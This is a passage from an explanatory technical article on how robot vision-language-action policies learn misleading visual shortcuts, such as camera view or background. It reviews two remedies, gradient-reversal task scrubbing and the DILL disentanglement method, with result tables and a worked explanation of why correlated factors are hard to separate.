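5. The policy also learns to reproduce the demonstrated movements in the usual way.

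With θ for the visual weights, φ for the classifier's weights and η for the learning rate, the updates are

θ ← θ − η(∇L_action − w∇L_task)

φ ← φ − ηw∇L_task.

L_action and L_task are the errors in predicting movements and tasks, and *w* determines how strongly the method opposes the classifier.

A version with only two trainable numbers, *a* and *c*, shows the effect. Let *z* be 1 for the left camera and −1 for the right, and suppose each camera always goes with its own task. The visual part outputs *az*, and the classifier multiplies it by *c* and guesses the left-camera task if the result is positive. While *a* and *c* are both positive, the classifier is right, and the reversed gradient lowers *a*. Once *a* is negative, the classifier is always wrong, so its own training lowers *c*. When *c* is also negative, the classifier is right again, and the reversed gradient raises *a*.

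The signal for the left camera therefore keeps switching between positive and negative. A policy that used it to choose a task would have to relearn its meaning after each switch, while the words of the instruction keep the same meaning. But the signal still identifies the camera at any given moment. Gerigk and colleagues similarly found that in the real networks, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features.

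They tested scrubbing with the large camera difference and with the coloured backgrounds. The table gives average percentages without and with scrubbing:

| Model and cue | Shortcut rate | Success in crossed test | Success with training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, camera | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA with older vision-language model, camera | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA without earlier robot training, camera | 17 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 34 → 66 |
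| MiniVLA, camera | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0, camera | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5, camera | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| SmolVLA, background | 0 → 0 | 5 → 86 | 98 → 95 |
| SmolVLA with older vision-language model, background | 100 → 0 | 0 → 83 | 90 → 89 |
| SmolVLA without earlier robot training, background | 100 → 0 | 0 → 45 | 95 → 50 |
| π0, background | 100 → 0 | 0 → 62 | 94 → 85 |
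| π0.5, background | 100 → 39 | 0 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

This is direct evidence that a change to training can reduce cue-following without changing the recordings. Standard SmolVLA improved greatly even though it had never followed either cue, so scrubbing apparently also helped with other failures. In tests on a physical robot, where cup colour and background both indicated the wrong task, the shortcut rate fell from 27.5% to 0% for SmolVLA and from 100% to 0% for the version with an older vision-language model. Those tests used only one training run per condition.

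Scrubbing can also fail badly. With the camera cue, it worked in only two of three training runs of π0.5, and the model from the third run still followed the cue about 90% of the time. With the background cue, two models' success rates on the training pairs fell by 40 points or more. One possible reason is that scrubbing works against any visual feature that predicts the task, including useful ones. If one task takes place at a sink and another at a stove, seeing the sink helps the robot wash a plate but also identifies the task. Gerigk and colleagues tested only two tasks at a time and have not shown how well scrubbing works with many.

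The method needs task labels but no description of the cue, which would be a major advantage when the cue is unknown. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose *w* for each model and setting from one run's results in the crossed test. On LIBERO, the chosen values ranged from 0.5 for π0 to 12 for MiniVLA. Building that test requires knowing the cue, and Gerigk and colleagues say that choosing *w* from ordinary results alone is an unsolved problem. The reported figures are therefore probably better than a developer who doesn't know the cue could expect.

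### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, list changes that shouldn't affect the robot's actions: viewpoint, surroundings and lighting, differences between cameras, and image damage such as blur. Their method, DILL, uses these changes to train two networks on short video clips. One, the task encoder, learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under two different changes. The other, the domain encoder, learns to give similar outputs for different clips under the same change.

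For each clip, the training error is

−log( e^(s₊/τ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ) ),

where s₊ is the similarity to its matching clip, the values sₖ are the similarities to all the candidates, and τ sets how sharply the error distinguishes between them. With τ = 0.1 and two candidates, similarities of 0.9 to the match and 0.1 to the other clip give an error of about 0.0003. If the similarities are the other way round, the error is about 8.

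The researchers then train a robot policy that takes the current image and the instruction as input. One part of the policy predicts the task encoder's output for the next few moments of the recording. Another part describes the present and is penalized for statistical overlap with the domain encoder's output. A third part uses both outputs to choose the robot's movements. The task and domain encoders are needed only during training.

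For a crossed test, Kim and colleagues trained policies on five LIBERO tasks from the left and five others from the right, then swapped the views. They also left out parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | Success with training pairs | Success from an unfamiliar middle view | Success in crossed test | Follows the view in crossed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
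| Ordinary policy with augmented earlier training | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Predicts future features that mix task and appearance | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without the penalised description of the present | 60% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
| Full DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

The three versions that rarely followed the view all used outputs from encoders trained to separate task from appearance. Despite the method's name, predicting the future did not reduce the shortcut. The policy did at least as well in the crossed test without this prediction, though it succeeded less often with the training pairs. Predicting ordinary future features hardly helped either.

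In an experiment on a physical robot, the view had indicated the target's colour during training. An ordinary policy followed this cue in 47.2% of crossed trials. Full DILL never followed it, and neither did a version that used the task encoder's output for the present instead of the future. Full DILL carried out 80.2% of commands and the other version 83.3%, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary policy.

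Augmentation alone reduced the shortcut only from 73% to 69%, a much smaller drop than in the experiment with the tissue and snack bags. This is probably because Kim and colleagues augmented recordings used for earlier training, while the later LIBERO recordings still linked each task to a view. Xing and colleagues instead augmented the recordings that contained the misleading link. Varying the images in earlier training may do little to stop a policy from learning a shortcut in its final training data.

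DILL also improved average robustness, succeeding in 69.1% of episodes across four kinds of visual change in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and 38.2% for an ordinary policy trained on the same augmented data. But OpenVLA-OFT did better than DILL with new lighting and much better with new backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%). It also succeeded more often in the original episodes (95.3% against 81.6%).

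Training the encoders took 273 hours on an A100 graphics processor, though developers can reuse them. Training the policy took 42% more computing than usual, while its response time barely changed. The larger limitation is that the list of changes has to include the relevant cue or something similar. On the physical robot, DILL also helped with cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, none of which were on the list. But Kim and colleagues caution that it doesn't address misleading patterns in object layouts, instructions or the demonstrators' habits. They also note that a background that is irrelevant in one task can matter in another.

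### Why correlated factors are hard to separate

Many methods for recovering an image's latent factors without labels rely on making the outputs statistically independent. This works poorly when the factors are correlated in the training data, which is the same condition that makes a shortcut possible.

Let *x* be 1 or −1 depending on whether the target is on the left or right, and let *z* be 1 or −1 depending on the background. Each value is equally common, and the two factors agree in 90% of episodes, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A network that reports *x* and *z* separately has found the true factors, but a penalty for correlated outputs counts against it. It can avoid the penalty by reporting

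(x + z)/√2 and (x − z)/√2,

which have zero correlation. The first output varies far more in training, with a variance of 1.8 compared with 0.2, so a policy would probably rely on it. In a crossed test, where *x* and *z* disagree, this output is always zero and says nothing about where the target is.

Requiring full independence doesn't solve the problem. The position *x* is independent of whether the two factors agree, so a network could meet the requirement by encoding *x* and this agreement. It could equally meet it by encoding the background *z* and the agreement. Both encodings contain all the information, and the requirement doesn't favour the one based on the target.

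A simulator can provide extra information about which part of the representation should stay the same by drawing the same scene against two backgrounds. DILL's encoders learn from such pairs, with appearance changes that the researchers choose. This requires the same separate control over visual factors as a good crossed test.

The problem may still return when the robot policy is trained. In the LIBERO recordings, the view identifies which group of five tasks the robot is doing, so a description of the present that shares no information with the view cannot easily contain the task group either. This might explain why DILL without future prediction succeeded in only 50% of episodes with the training pairs. Full DILL reached 66%, possibly because the prediction supplies the missing information about the task.

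### Which remedies lower the shortcut rate?

| Remedy | What designers must know or supply | Effect on cue-following in a crossed test |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of a shared task | The likely cue, and demonstrations from both views | Average score fell from 0.6 to 0 |
| Synthetic camera views | The likely cue, and a model that can redraw the scene | Average score fell from 0.6 to 0.15 |
| Random colour patches in KAGE-Bench | That colour doesn't matter and position does | Not measured |
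| Object masks | Software that finds every relevant object | Not measured directly, but agents still won when the Pong opponent stopped |
| Guided attention | Human labels for relevant regions | Not measured |
| Task scrubbing | Task labels, and a crossed test for choosing *w* | Fell to 0% in most simulated tests, but only to 28% and 39% for π0.5 |
| DILL | A list of irrelevant visual changes | Fell from 73% to 5% in simulation and from 47.2% to 0% on a robot |

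The table doesn't rank the methods, because the tasks, policies and ways of counting shortcuts differ. The direct evidence supports task scrubbing, DILL and breaking the link in the recordings. Colour patches and guided attention may also reduce shortcuts, but so far they have only been shown to improve average robustness.

A lower shortcut rate doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task. With scrubbing, π0 stopped following the camera cue but still failed in 52% of crossed episodes, and MiniVLA failed in 74%. In a kitchen, putting the wrong object on the stove may be worse than dropping the right one, so replacing the first failure with the second can still be an improvement.
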